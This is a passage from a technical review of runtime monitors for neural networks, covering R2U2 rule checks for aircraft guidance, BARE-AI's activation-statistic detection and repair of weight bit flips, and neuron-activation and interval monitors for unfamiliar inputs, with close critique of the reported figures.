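R2U2's verdict controls a switch between the network and a fallback, which might be a simpler guidance method or a command to stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. The 2024 study adds a second network as an intermediate option. The first network was better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt, so the system should change to the second when a spot of dirt covers an area critical to the first.

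Timing rules also prevent rapid switching back and forth between networks. In an example from the 2023 conference version of the study, He and Schumann allow a switch to the second network only if that network has been inactive for the last 20 seconds, the time is after 11:00 and the image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds.

The studies report the behaviour of the two networks in some detail but give no detection rate or false-positive rate for R2U2. They also do not compare runs with and without the switch. Their method for deriving sensible rules from simulations is useful, but it is unknown how many accidents those rules would prevent.

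### Weighing uncertain evidence

During a flight, no signal gives the aircraft's true position. The monitor can read a navigation system such as GPS, but He and Schumann do not treat its readings as verified. The monitor therefore has to infer from several fallible signs whether the guidance network is working, and R2U2 includes Bayesian networks for this purpose. A Bayesian network stores how likely each sign is under each possible cause and calculates from the observed signs how probable each cause is.

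Suppose that dirt blocks the camera on 1% of runs. An image check raises an alarm on 90% of blocked runs and 5% of clear ones. When the alarm goes off, the probability of a blocked camera is

0.01 × 0.90 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

If a second check, for sudden jumps in the guidance network's output, raises an alarm on 60% of runs with a blocked camera and 10% of runs with a clear one, alarms from both checks raise the probability that the camera is blocked to about 52%. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent once we know whether the camera is blocked. Poor light could trigger both alarms, and 52% would then be too high unless the Bayesian network includes poor light as another cause.

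The Bayesian part did not contribute to the reported results. In their paper, He and colleagues state that they combined the alarms with simple true-or-false conditions, and they describe a Bayesian network as a more elaborate variant. The 2024 study includes a Bayesian network in its architecture but reports no probabilities from it. Kulkarni and Schumann (2025), in *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, have since developed the combination of R2U2 and Bayesian networks for fault diagnosis. Bayesian networks that model time directly tend to need too much computation, so their design uses R2U2 to handle durations and sequences and an ordinary Bayesian network to handle the probabilities.

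### A correct monitor and a sufficient requirement

R2U2 can be shown to apply its formulas correctly, and the work of checking this exposed errors. Aurandt and colleagues wrote proofs for all the operators that R2U2 implements directly and used a program verifier to check the code of 25 operators. They found that a queue with a single slot always appeared empty in an earlier design. The latest release still gave every queue two extra slots to mask such errors. The verifier also detected sums that could grow too large for their storage and wrap around to negative numbers, which could turn an alarm into an all-clear in a check for excessive values. Such sums now stop at the largest number that fits.

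The proofs cover a software version written in Rust, so an FPGA version would need its own proofs. They also leave out the compiler that translates formulas into instructions, and the verifier could not handle some of the code, including decimal arithmetic.

A correct monitor will enforce even a badly written formula. He and colleagues wanted an alarm if a large heading error persisted for more than ten seconds. Their printed formula requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until, within nine seconds, it falls to 8 degrees or less. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so a single reading of 9 would trigger the alarm, even if the aircraft was turning smoothly back towards the runway's direction. In the 2024 study, two rules are both described as requiring a minimum speed, but the formula for one of them sets a maximum. These are probably slips in preparing the papers, but no proof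 about R2U2's operators would reveal them.

A rule may leave gaps even when it matches its author's intent. The 3-metre rule permits an offset of 9 metres for four samples, then 2.9 metres for one, with this pattern repeating indefinitely. The operating-hours rule has a real gap, since it permits operation until 14:30 although performance drops after 14:00 according to the 2024 study. The 2022 study found satisfactory performance only until about 13:00.

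The larger problem is that the rule uses the network's own estimate of the offset. If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and the network estimates 1 metre, the counter stays at zero even though the circuit is working correctly. The other rules catch some of these errors, such as an output that freezes or jumps, or a starting position that does not match the navigation system's, but an estimate that drifts slowly from the true offset could satisfy them all.

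The rules for choosing a network have the same problem. The second network makes substantial errors when the aircraft is far to one side, so the system should use the first one there. But if the second network is active and underestimates the offset, the rule for switching to the first may never trigger. Comparing the estimate with an independent position measurement throughout the run would help, provided that measurement was accurate enough to detect an error of a few metres. The monitor could also check the network's internal values for signs of an unfamiliar image, which R2U2's design allows but the runway study did not try.

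### Later work on runtime assurance

Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) later applied formal verification (mathematical proof) to the simplex architecture, in which a trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one violates a safety property. Such a proof can establish that the handover works as specified, but whether the handover happens in time still depends on the safety property and the signal used to check it.

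Errors can also arise between the sensor and the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, developed a logic for working out which rules can still be trusted when a channel loses, repeats, reorders or corrupts readings. The 3-metre rule is vulnerable to all four. In the series above, losing the 2.9 at sample 4 would join two runs of large offsets and raise the alarm two samples early. Swapping samples 4 and 5 would delay the alarm by one sample. If the channel changed the 3.8 at sample 7 to 2.8, the counter would restart and there would be no alarm in the ten samples.

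A rule that checks only whether the offset ever exceeded 3 metres gives the same result for the whole series even if the channel reorders or repeats readings. It can still fail if the channel loses or corrupts the only reading above 3 metres, and it would raise an alarm at every brief error that the five-sample rule was meant to ignore.

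## BARE-AI: detecting flipped memory bits from activation statistics

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues proposed BARE-AI in October 2026 as a defence against bit flips in stored weights. It learns from examples what a network's activations look like when the weights are intact, and raises an alarm when the activations look different. This differs from R2U2, which applies rules that engineers wrote and can read. BARE-AI looks for the effects of a changed weight on the calculation, whereas hashes and sums check the weights themselves.

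In BARE-AI, counters collect statistics for each layer, and a small trained classifier called PULSE uses them to detect attacks. An index then identifies the affected layers, and a repair routine resets the suspicious weights in those layers.

### From activations to statistics

Rahaman and colleagues call their circuits *AI performance counters*. For a layer with activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, three of the main statistics are:

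- Sparsity, the share of activations that are zero or nearly zero: S = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* **1**(|*aᵢ*| < ε). The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small limit.
- Entropy, a measure of how widely the activations spread over different values: H = −Σ*ₖ* *pₖ* log *pₖ*. Here *pₖ* is the share of activations that fall into bin *k* of a histogram.
- Kurtosis, a measure of how much the extreme values dominate: K = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* (*aᵢ* − μ)⁴ / σ⁴, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

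A fourth statistic, cosine drift, compares the activations with a stored profile from clean runs. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. The full set also includes the mean, the variance, the sum of squares and a measure of change in the frequency spectrum.

The four-unit layer from the first section shows how these statistics change. Its inputs were 2 and 1, and its weight pairs were (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, −2) and (3, −1). If the weights are 8-bit numbers, flipping the highest bit of the first −1 turns it into 127, while flipping the lowest bit of the last −1 turns it into −2. The final row of the table uses the original weights with the inputs 1 and 2.

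| Case | Activations | Mean | Sparsity | Entropy (bits) | Kurtosis | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 3, 0, 5 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Highest bit flipped | 255, 3, 0, 5 | 65.75 | 25% | 2 | 2.33 | 0.98 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 0, 3, 0, 4 | 1.75 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| New input, no flip | 1, 3, 0, 1 | 1.25 | 25% | 1.5 | 2.10 | 0.28 |

The large flip stands out, but the small one changes the statistics less than an ordinary new input does. Sparsity alone cannot separate even the large flip from the new input. Real layers average over many more units, which makes the mean and sparsity steadier but also dilutes the effect of a single flip. Kurtosis is much more sensitive to a single extreme value. It is 3 for a bell curve but 4,094 when one of 4,096 otherwise equal activations is different.

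Some of these statistics suit a small circuit better than others. Kurtosis needs only running sums of the activations and of their second, third and fourth powers. Entropy needs a counter for every bin. Cosine drift needs much more memory if the circuit compares complete lists of activations, because it has to store a list as long as the layer's output. The first layer of ResNet-18 produces about 800,000 activations for a standard ImageNet picture, yet Rahaman and colleagues put the monitor's entire memory at a few kilobytes. The circuit presumably compares shorter summaries, which may be less informative.

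### How PULSE judges, locates and repairs

Rahaman and colleagues trained PULSE on labelled statistics from clean and attacked copies of networks. In their experiments, the detector combines three classifiers by weighted vote. Two of them, a random forest and XGBoost, consist of many decision trees, and the third is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order and can pick up relations between layers. Training happens before deployment, so the chip never has to run a second, clean copy of the network.

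After an alarm, the *Activation Shift Index* (ASI) measures how far each layer's statistics have moved from their clean values:

ASI = (1/*k*) Σ*ⱼ* |(*vⱼ* − *vⱼ*ᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ) / (*vⱼ*ᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ + δ)|,

where *v*₁ to *vₖ* are the layer's statistics and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the mean, sparsity, entropy and kurtosis in the table, the index is about 8.3 after the large flip, 0.34 for the new input and 0.08 after the small flip. Including drift would make the result depend almost entirely on δ, because its clean value is zero.

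BARE-AI subtracts each layer's usual index from its current index and flags the layer if the difference is more than two standard deviations above the mean difference. The highest score was in the first layer of ResNet-18 and in the seventh of 24 blocks of the language model BERT-Large. Rahaman and colleagues do not report how often the flagged layers were the ones with flipped bits. A damaged layer passes wrong numbers to the next layer, whose statistics may then shift even if its own bits are intact.

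For every weight *w* in a flagged layer, the repair step calculates *z* = (*w* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's clean weights. If the absolute value of *z* exceeds a limit, BARE-AI replaces the weight with the mean. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the limit is 4. If a flip in the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶, the repair sets it to 0, which is close to the original value.

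Sign flips are harder to repair. If 0.1 becomes −0.1, *z* is only −2 and the error stays. If 0.3 becomes −0.3, *z* is −6 and the repair sets the weight to 0, but it would also have reset the undamaged 0.3, whose *z* was 6. When the mean is close to zero, the filter cannot distinguish a large weight with the wrong sign from a correct one.

### Detection on vision models

Rahaman and colleagues tested detection on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processor, using software in place of the counters. They attacked three image classifiers with random bit flips, flips in sensitive weights, and *progressive bit search*, which repeatedly looks for the most damaging flip. Each cell below gives the network's accuracy after the attack, followed by BARE-AI's detection accuracy.

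| Attack | ViT-B (85% before) | ResNet-50 (80% before) | MobileNetV2 (78% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 50%; 90% | 47%; 89% | 45%; 88% |
| Flips in sensitive weights | 42%; 93% | 38%; 92% | 35%; 91% |
| Progressive bit search | 25%; 96% | 22%; 95% | 20%; 95% |

Detection accuracy appears to be the share of correct verdicts across clean and attacked runs, so it is not the same as the detection rate. The highest figures, around 98%, come from older networks such as ResNet-18, AlexNet and VGG-16.

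The detector also worked on attacks that were not in its training data. After training on progressive bit search, it scored 95.5% on that attack and 93.8% on random flips. Rahaman and colleagues then tested it against an attacker who knew which statistics BARE-AI monitors and designed attacks to keep them normal. Detection accuracy was 94.3% on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B, which is encouraging, since many detectors fail once an attacker takes them into account.

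The loss was among the statistics that contributed most to detection, but calculating it normally requires the correct answer for each image, which a chip in use does not have. Some of the accuracy in software may therefore depend on information that the hardware counters could not supply.

### False alarms and small flips

Rahaman and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 2.9 to 4.2% in tests with one to eight random flips in ResNet-18 and ViT-B, and 3.6 to 3.9% in tests with 100 targeted or 1,000 random flips. On the 25-frame-a-second camera from the first section, a rate of 3.6% would mean 54 false alarms a minute. Letting each alarm trigger a repair would be risky, since the repair could alter a healthy network many times an hour.

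A separate experiment sorted the results by the part of a floating-point number in which the flip occurred.

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The two error columns probably give shares of all runs, clean and attacked together. The figures in the last row cannot be error rates in the usual sense, because a detector that was right on at least 85% of clean runs and 80% of attacked runs would have an overall accuracy of at least 80%. If half the runs were clean, the false-positive rate in that row would be 20 to 30%.

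The differences in false-positive rate between the rows are also puzzling. A clean run contains no flips, so a finished detector should have the same false-positive rate whichever bits an attacker might target. Perhaps Rahaman and colleagues trained or adjusted the detector separately for each group of bits, which a defender could not do without knowing which bits would be attacked.

Flips in the fraction usually do little damage, so missing them may be acceptable. The tests of TERMon address more directly whether such harmless flips leave any trace in activation statistics. The weak result for fraction bits is hard to reconcile with the results for random flips. A 32-bit number has 23 fraction bits, so about 72% of random flips land in the fraction. Even with the best figure from each row, accuracy on single random flips should be about 81%, but Rahaman and colleagues report 91.3%. The two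 experiments may have used different number formats or detector settings.

None of this shows how the monitor reacts to unusual but harmless inputs. Rahaman and colleagues moved the detector between datasets, for example from ImageNet photographs to house numbers, and its accuracy averaged 94.8%. For these tests they report missed attacks but not false alarms, and they leave ordinary changes in the input to future work. The same group's earlier paper, *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025), describes using performance counters to detect adversarial inputs. If an altered image and an altered weight can both disturb the monitor's statistics, an alarm alone does not show which caused it.

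### Language models and the limits of repair

Detection was less reliable on language models, with accuracies from 74% on BERT-Large to 95% on an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B. Rahaman and colleagues give no false-positive figures for these models, so the detection rates are unknown. Repair was also much less successful on language models than on most vision models.

| Network and attack | Before attack | After attack | After repair | Detection accuracy |
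|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 10 flips | 83.4% | 11.2% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-18, 15 flips | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B, 20 flips | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18, 100 sign flips | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B, 100 sign flips | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% | 96.3% |
| BERT-Large, 200 flips | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 100 sign flips | 67.3% | 21.5% | 27.6% | 82.4% |
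| Qwen3-0.6B, 100 sign flips | 67.8% | 14.8% | 28.2% | 84.1% |

The last two models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would be right about half the time, so both repaired models were still useless for the task.

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the poor repair to the depth of language models, in which errors accumulate as the model generates text. That explanation doesn't fit BERT-Large well, because it generates no text and only marks the answer to a question in an existing passage. The type of attack may matter as much as the type of model. The successful repairs followed attacks with 10 to 20 flips, while the language models had 100 or 200. Vision models with 100 sign flips were also only partly repaired, as the arithmetic of the filter would suggest. The sign-flip attack is also easy to carry out, since it picks large weights and needs neither data nor a search.

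Elsewhere, Rahaman and colleagues report a "recovery" of 93.8% for ViT-B after an attack that left it with the same 24.9% accuracy. The undamaged network classified only 81.2% of images correctly, so the 93.8% cannot be an accuracy. The accuracies in the table better show what the repair achieves.

Resetting large weights after a false alarm could itself damage the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few exceptionally important weights to zero in five language models. In one, OLMo-1B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose more than 3,600-fold. In five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing weights chosen only by size had no measurable effect. The danger therefore depends on the model, and a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

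### What the circuit costs

The hardware figures come from synthesis, in which software translates a circuit description into the gates of a particular manufacturing process and estimates their area, speed and power. Rahaman and colleagues used a 28-nanometre process. They trained a much smaller neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, to imitate the ensemble's decisions, and synthesised that network with the counters instead of the three classifiers from their experiments.

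| Network | Monitor area (mm²) | Added area | Added energy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.080 | 3.50% | 2.37% | 9.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.131 | 3.87% | 2.51% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.155 | 3.43% | 2.58% | 11.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0.260 | 3.82% | 2.48% | 9.3% |

The small classifier always takes up 0.043 mm², and the counters account for the rest. The classifier's accuracy is not reported, so nobody has yet shown that one version of BARE-AI achieves both 98% accuracy and an area overhead below 4%. Attacks spread over several layers are a particular concern, because Rahaman and colleagues credit the LSTM with helping to detect them, and the small network has no comparable way of processing the layers in sequence.

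The percentages also depend on the accelerator's size. Rahaman and colleagues started from Eyeriss, a research chip that measured 12.25 mm² in a 65-nanometre process, and estimated that it would shrink to 2.27 mm² at 28 nanometres. For larger networks they assumed larger accelerators, up to 6.78 mm² for VGG-16. If VGG-16 ran on the smallest of these accelerators instead, its monitor would add about 11% to the area. They did not synthesise a monitor for any language model.

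The classifier reaches a decision in only about six clock cycles, but AlexNet's running time rises by 60 milliseconds, so most of the delay presumably comes from collecting and processing the statistics. With 20 counters, the added time falls to 6.3% and detection accuracy is 93.6%. Adding more counters improves accuracy very little.

The monitor is easier to protect because it is small. Its memory fits on the accelerator chip, in a type of cell that Rowhammer does not affect. Rahaman and colleagues suggest building three copies of the classifier and taking a majority vote, which would add 0.086 mm² and bring the total added area on the AlexNet accelerator to about 7%. The choice of memory cell doesn't address laser pulses or voltage disturbances, which could also upset circuits on the chip.

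### Comparison with error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code stores extra check bits with the data. In a simple version, seven positions hold four data bits and three check bits. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each group must contain an even number of ones. The word 0110011 passes all three checks. If position 6 flips, the second and third checks fail. The first positions they cover, 2 and 4, add up to 6, the position of the error, so the memory can flip the bit back.

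If two bits flipped, the check bits would point to the wrong position. An extra check over the whole word detects that two bits have changed but cannot locate them. The usual memory code includes this check, so it corrects one flip per word and detects two. According to *Reliable Associative Lookup in Content-Addressable Memory* (2026), it typically adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. A code that corrects two flips needs 14 check bits, or 21.9%.

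Rahaman and colleagues argue that this growth makes codes unsuitable against strong attacks. If *t* is the number of flips a code can correct, its storage overhead is roughly

*r* ≈ (share of weight bits protected) × *t* log₂ *n* / *k*,

where each codeword has *n* bits, *k* of them data. BARE-AI's overhead is αLK, where L is the number of layers, K the number of counters per layer and α the cost of one counter. The number of flips does not appear.

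Both formulas are reasonable, but they measure different things. The *t* in the first is the number of flips *per codeword*, not in the whole model. If an attacker flips 100 bits in 100 different words, a code with *t* = 1 restores every one exactly, with the same overhead as for a single flip. The overhead grows only if the code's designer wants to guarantee correction of more flips per word. BARE-AI has the same overhead for every attack because it offers no such guarantee, and its repair gets worse as flips accumulate. The repaired ResNet-18 reached 58.4% accuracy after 50 sign flips and 46.9% after 100.

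Concentrated attacks are still a concern because several flips in one word can overwhelm the standard error-correcting code on graphics processors, as *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed. Stronger codes take longer to decode. In the 16-nanometre design in *High-throughput Low-latency Hardware Implementation of BCH Decoders* (Lagendijk, Song and colleagues, 2026), increasing the check bits in a 256-bit codeword from 17 to 33 raised the decoding time from 2 to 8 nanoseconds.

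However, stronger protection does not necessarily require proportionally more storage. *REACH* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared codes with roughly the same share of check bits but different lengths. When one bit in 1,000 is wrong at random, the calculated chance that decoding fails is 0.3% for a 32-byte block and about 3 in 100 trillion for a 2-kilobyte block. The longer code needs a more complex decoder and more memory traffic. In REACH, changing 32 bytes means moving 320 to 576 bytes, which is tolerable for a language model's weights because the chip reads them constantly and rarely changes them. The calculation assumes random errors, so it is of little use for predicting how well the code protects against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

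SANAI, the code hidden in a network's own weights, is an even more direct counterexample and needs no extra memory. Rahaman and colleagues published it a month after BARE-AI. For language models, each codeword covers 12 weights and can correct 12 errors. An attack that flips only sign bits changes at most one bit per weight, so it can't cause more errors in a codeword than the code can correct. Ten flips cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a general knowledge test from 71% to 27%, and SANAI restored it to exactly 71%. It did the same after more than a million sign flips. These results assume that the check bits stay intact, and software has to make the repair after the circuit raises an alarm.

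The SANAI study also reports the area of a conventional-code circuit for a small accelerator. The circuit, which corrects two flips per block, took up 0.0096 mm² in a 45-nanometre process. BARE-AI's monitor for ResNet-18 is more than ten times as large, even in the finer 28-nanometre process, although a faster accelerator would need several of the correcting circuits. The conventional code's larger overhead is the memory for its check bits, which take up 1.22 megabytes for ResNet-18.

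BARE-AI has no clear speed advantage over error-correcting memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that switching on error correction slows AI workloads by up to 10% on the RTX A6000, the model of graphics processor used in the BARE-AI experiments. BARE-AI's estimated slowdown is about the same, though for a different kind of chip. The Hacker News (2025) reported that error correction also takes up 6.25% of the memory. BARE-AI is most plausibly useful in small devices without error-correcting memory, because data-centre memory often has error-correcting codes built in.

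Activation statistics might also reveal errors that a memory code cannot, such as faulty arithmetic or weights that malicious software overwrites through the normal path. A code misses these overwrites because the memory calculates new check bits to match. Rahaman and colleagues did not test BARE-AI on either case, but they point out that it can work alongside a code. They also propose protecting PULSE's own parameters with the standard code, whose 12.5% storage overhead on a few kilobytes is only a few hundred bytes.

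## Neuron activation patterns: detecting unfamiliar inputs

BARE-AI reduces each layer to a few statistics, which don't show which neuron produced which value. An older kind of monitor keeps that information but stores only one bit per neuron. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons are active when a network classifies its training images correctly. It later warns if an image activates a combination unlike any it recorded. It is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than damaged weights.

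### Patterns and comfort zones

The monitor reads a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to large features of an image. The layer must use the common ReLU function, which changes negative values to zero. A neuron is "on" (1) if its activation is above zero and "off" (0) otherwise, so a layer of *d* neurons produces a pattern of *d* bits.

For each class *c*, the monitor starts with the set Z₀(*c*). This contains the patterns of all training images that belong to the class and that the network classified correctly. It then enlarges the set step by step:

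Zᵧ(*c*) = Zᵧ₋₁(*c*) ∪ {*p* : *p* differs in exactly one bit from some pattern in Zᵧ₋₁(*c*)}.

After γ steps, the set contains every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ bits. Cheng and colleagues call this set the γ-comfort zone. The network assigns each new image a class, and the monitor warns if the image's pattern lies outside that class's comfort zone.

Suppose the layer has six neurons, and three training images of stop signs gave the patterns 101001, 101011 and 111001. The first pattern came from the activations 2.1, 0, 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.3. The network now classifies four new images as stop signs.

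| New pattern | Bits that differ from each stored pattern | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101001 | 0, 1, 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| 101111 | 2, 1, 3 | warn | accept | accept |
| 011011 | 3, 2, 2 | warn | warn | accept |
| 010110 | 6, 5, 5 | warn | warn | warn |

Six neurons have 64 possible patterns. The comfort zone contains 3 of them at γ = 0, 16 at γ = 1 and 38 at γ = 2, so with γ = 2 the monitor would accept most patterns picked at random. Sateesan and Dushku abandoned a 24-bit fingerprint design for this reason before turning to the range checks of TERMon. To keep false alarms low, they had to allow 10 differing bits, and a single stored fingerprint then matched 27.1% of all possible fingerprints.

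### Circuits and storage

On/off patterns suit hardware because a circuit only has to compare each activation with zero and store one bit. A 40-neuron pattern takes 5 bytes, while the activations themselves take 160 bytes in 32-bit format. The circuit compares two patterns by counting the positions where they differ.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. A training set of 60,000 images can produce up to 60,000 of them, which take up 300 kilobytes at 40 bits each. With γ = 2, the monitor also accepts the 820 neighbours that differ from each recorded pattern in one or two bits. A circuit could count differing bits instead of storing the neighbours, but it would then have to compare each new image's pattern with thousands of recorded ones.

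Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart that checks one neuron at a time and merges branches with the same outcome. A lookup takes at most one check per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. Adding neighbours can simplify the diagram. If the zone contains 001 and the first bit is allowed to vary, the diagram only needs to check that the second bit is 0 and the third is 1.

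In the worst case, though, such a diagram grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, and another group's 8-gigabyte computer ran out of memory while building a diagram for 84. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence a given class. In the last layer before the output, those are the neurons with the largest weights leading to that class.

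### How often a warning marked an error

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor in software on two image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST and misclassified 1.19% of the test images. The other classified German traffic signs, but its monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Images | γ | Images flagged | Warnings that marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
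| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% (82 of 766) |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% (44 of 201) |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% (19 of 60) |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% (8 of 79) |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% (7 of 36) |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% (7 of 17) |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% (6 of 11) |

Cheng and colleagues published only the percentages. The counts in brackets match them exactly if the tests used 10,000 digits and 240 signs. The most impressive figure, 54.54%, would then be based on eleven warnings.

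At γ = 2, the network misread flagged digits about 27 times as often as digits in general. But the monitor flagged only 19 of the 119 digits the network misread, because the other 100 produced familiar patterns. At γ = 0, the monitor flagged 82 of the 119 but also raised 684 false alarms.

The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment measured how well activation patterns predict mistakes on ordinary images. It did not test how well they reveal unfamiliar ones.

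### From on/off patterns to intervals

An on/off pattern treats an activation of 0.02 the same as one of 500. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead store the smallest and largest activation of each neuron for each class. These intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor warns if an image's activations fall outside the box for the predicted class.

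In their example with two neurons, the training images of one class have activations of 0.3 to 0.52 in the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. For the other class, the ranges are 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. A new image with activations of 0.2 and 0.4 is outside all four ranges. An on/off monitor would accept it for either class, because both classes include training images that switch on both neurons.

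A single box may enclose a lot of empty space if the activations for a class form separate groups. Henzinger and colleagues therefore cluster the training activations and draw a box around each cluster.

A box needs two limits per neuron, regardless of the size of the training set. For 84 neurons, ten classes and three boxes per class, that is 5,040 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A circuit can check each activation against its limits as it arrives and store only whether each box has been violated. In software, the box monitor checked 10,000 digits at four layers in 2 seconds, while the on/off monitor took 17 seconds for a single layer. Octagons, which fit more closely and also limit combinations of two neurons, took 121 seconds. They detected less in one layer than boxes did in four, and raised more false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks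 using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also considered other shapes but kept boxes, partly because of the computation involved.

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections, then tested the monitor on images from all the classes. A simpler monitor, which warned when the network's top score was low, did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because objects from new classes often received high scores too. The boxes were less reliable for traffic signs, where fewer than 1,000 training images per class were too few to establish the normal ranges of neuron activation. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged those boxes by 10%.

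In one version of the experiment, they also built the boxes from the test images of the known classes, and the false alarms disappeared. A box always contains the points used to build it, so this result is little evidence of how many false alarms new images would cause.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a monitor accepts every correct prediction once its boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Each warning from such a monitor therefore marks a wrong answer. This guarantee would be very useful, but no finite set of images can show that the next one will not enlarge a box.

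### A guarantee for small disturbances

Two years after the first paper, Cheng (2020) reported that a monitor for a network that plans a vehicle's path raised false alarms on a laboratory race track. Slight changes in lighting could produce a new activation pattern. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* therefore calculates how much each neuron's value could change under a small disturbance and builds the monitor from these ranges.

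For example, the four-unit layer from the first section had inputs 2 and 1 and totals −1, 3, −2 and 5, which give the pattern 0101. If each input may vary by up to 1, the totals can range from −3 to 1, from 1 to 5, from −4 to 0 and from 1 to 9. The second and fourth neurons always stay on and the third stays off, but the first could be either, so the monitor stores both 0101 and 1101. The inputs 1 and 2, the harmless new input in the BARE-AI example, produce 1101. The original monitor would have warned about them at γ = 0, while the new one accepts them. An interval monitor would store the ranges themselves.

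To state the guarantee, choose a layer before the monitored one, or the input itself, and let *hⱼ*(*x*) be the *j*th value there for an input *x*. If some training input *t* satisfies

|*hⱼ*(*x*) − *hⱼ*(*t*)| ≤ Δ for every *j*,

then the monitor does not warn about *x*. Equivalently, a warning proves that no training input is within Δ of *x* in every value at the chosen layer.

The bound Δ applies to each value separately. If the chosen layer is the image itself, a small change in brightness may stay within the bound, but shifting the image by one pixel can change the pixels along an edge by much more than Δ. If any value changes by more than Δ, the monitor may or may not issue a warning.

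The proof therefore limits false alarms near the training data, but it does not guarantee detection or show that the network's answer is wrong when the monitor issues a warning. It even rules out some useful warnings. If an attacker alters a training image by no more than Δ per pixel and the network then fails, a monitor with this guarantee must accept the altered image.

The method also makes the monitor less sensitive. It treats the neurons' values as independent, so over several layers it usually overestimates their true ranges, and the monitor then accepts patterns that no small disturbance could produce. Cheng found that some versions raised no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning.

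On the race track, the best original monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.62%, and the robust version lowered it to 0.125%. On the 25-frame-a-second camera from the first section, that would cut false alarms from about nine a minute to about two. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates.

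### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Later research has focused on the difference between an unfamiliar input and an error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that a monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. In their experiments, choosing a monitor by that measure also failed to find the one that caught the most errors.

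No monitor is best at detecting every kind of unfamiliar input. *Monitizer* (2024) compared monitors on a digit classifier whose inputs were altered by noise, higher contrast, rotation and other changes, and found little agreement between the monitors' rankings for different changes. Tuning a monitor for one kind of change affected its performance on the others. In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe the published results as conflicting and cite an earlier test in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers. Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as only one part of monitoring an autonomous system.

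Newer interval monitors give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) counts the neurons whose activations fall outside their usual ranges, which would take only comparators and a counter in hardware. On 12 tabular datasets, it scored an anomaly higher than a normal case at least 79% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing.

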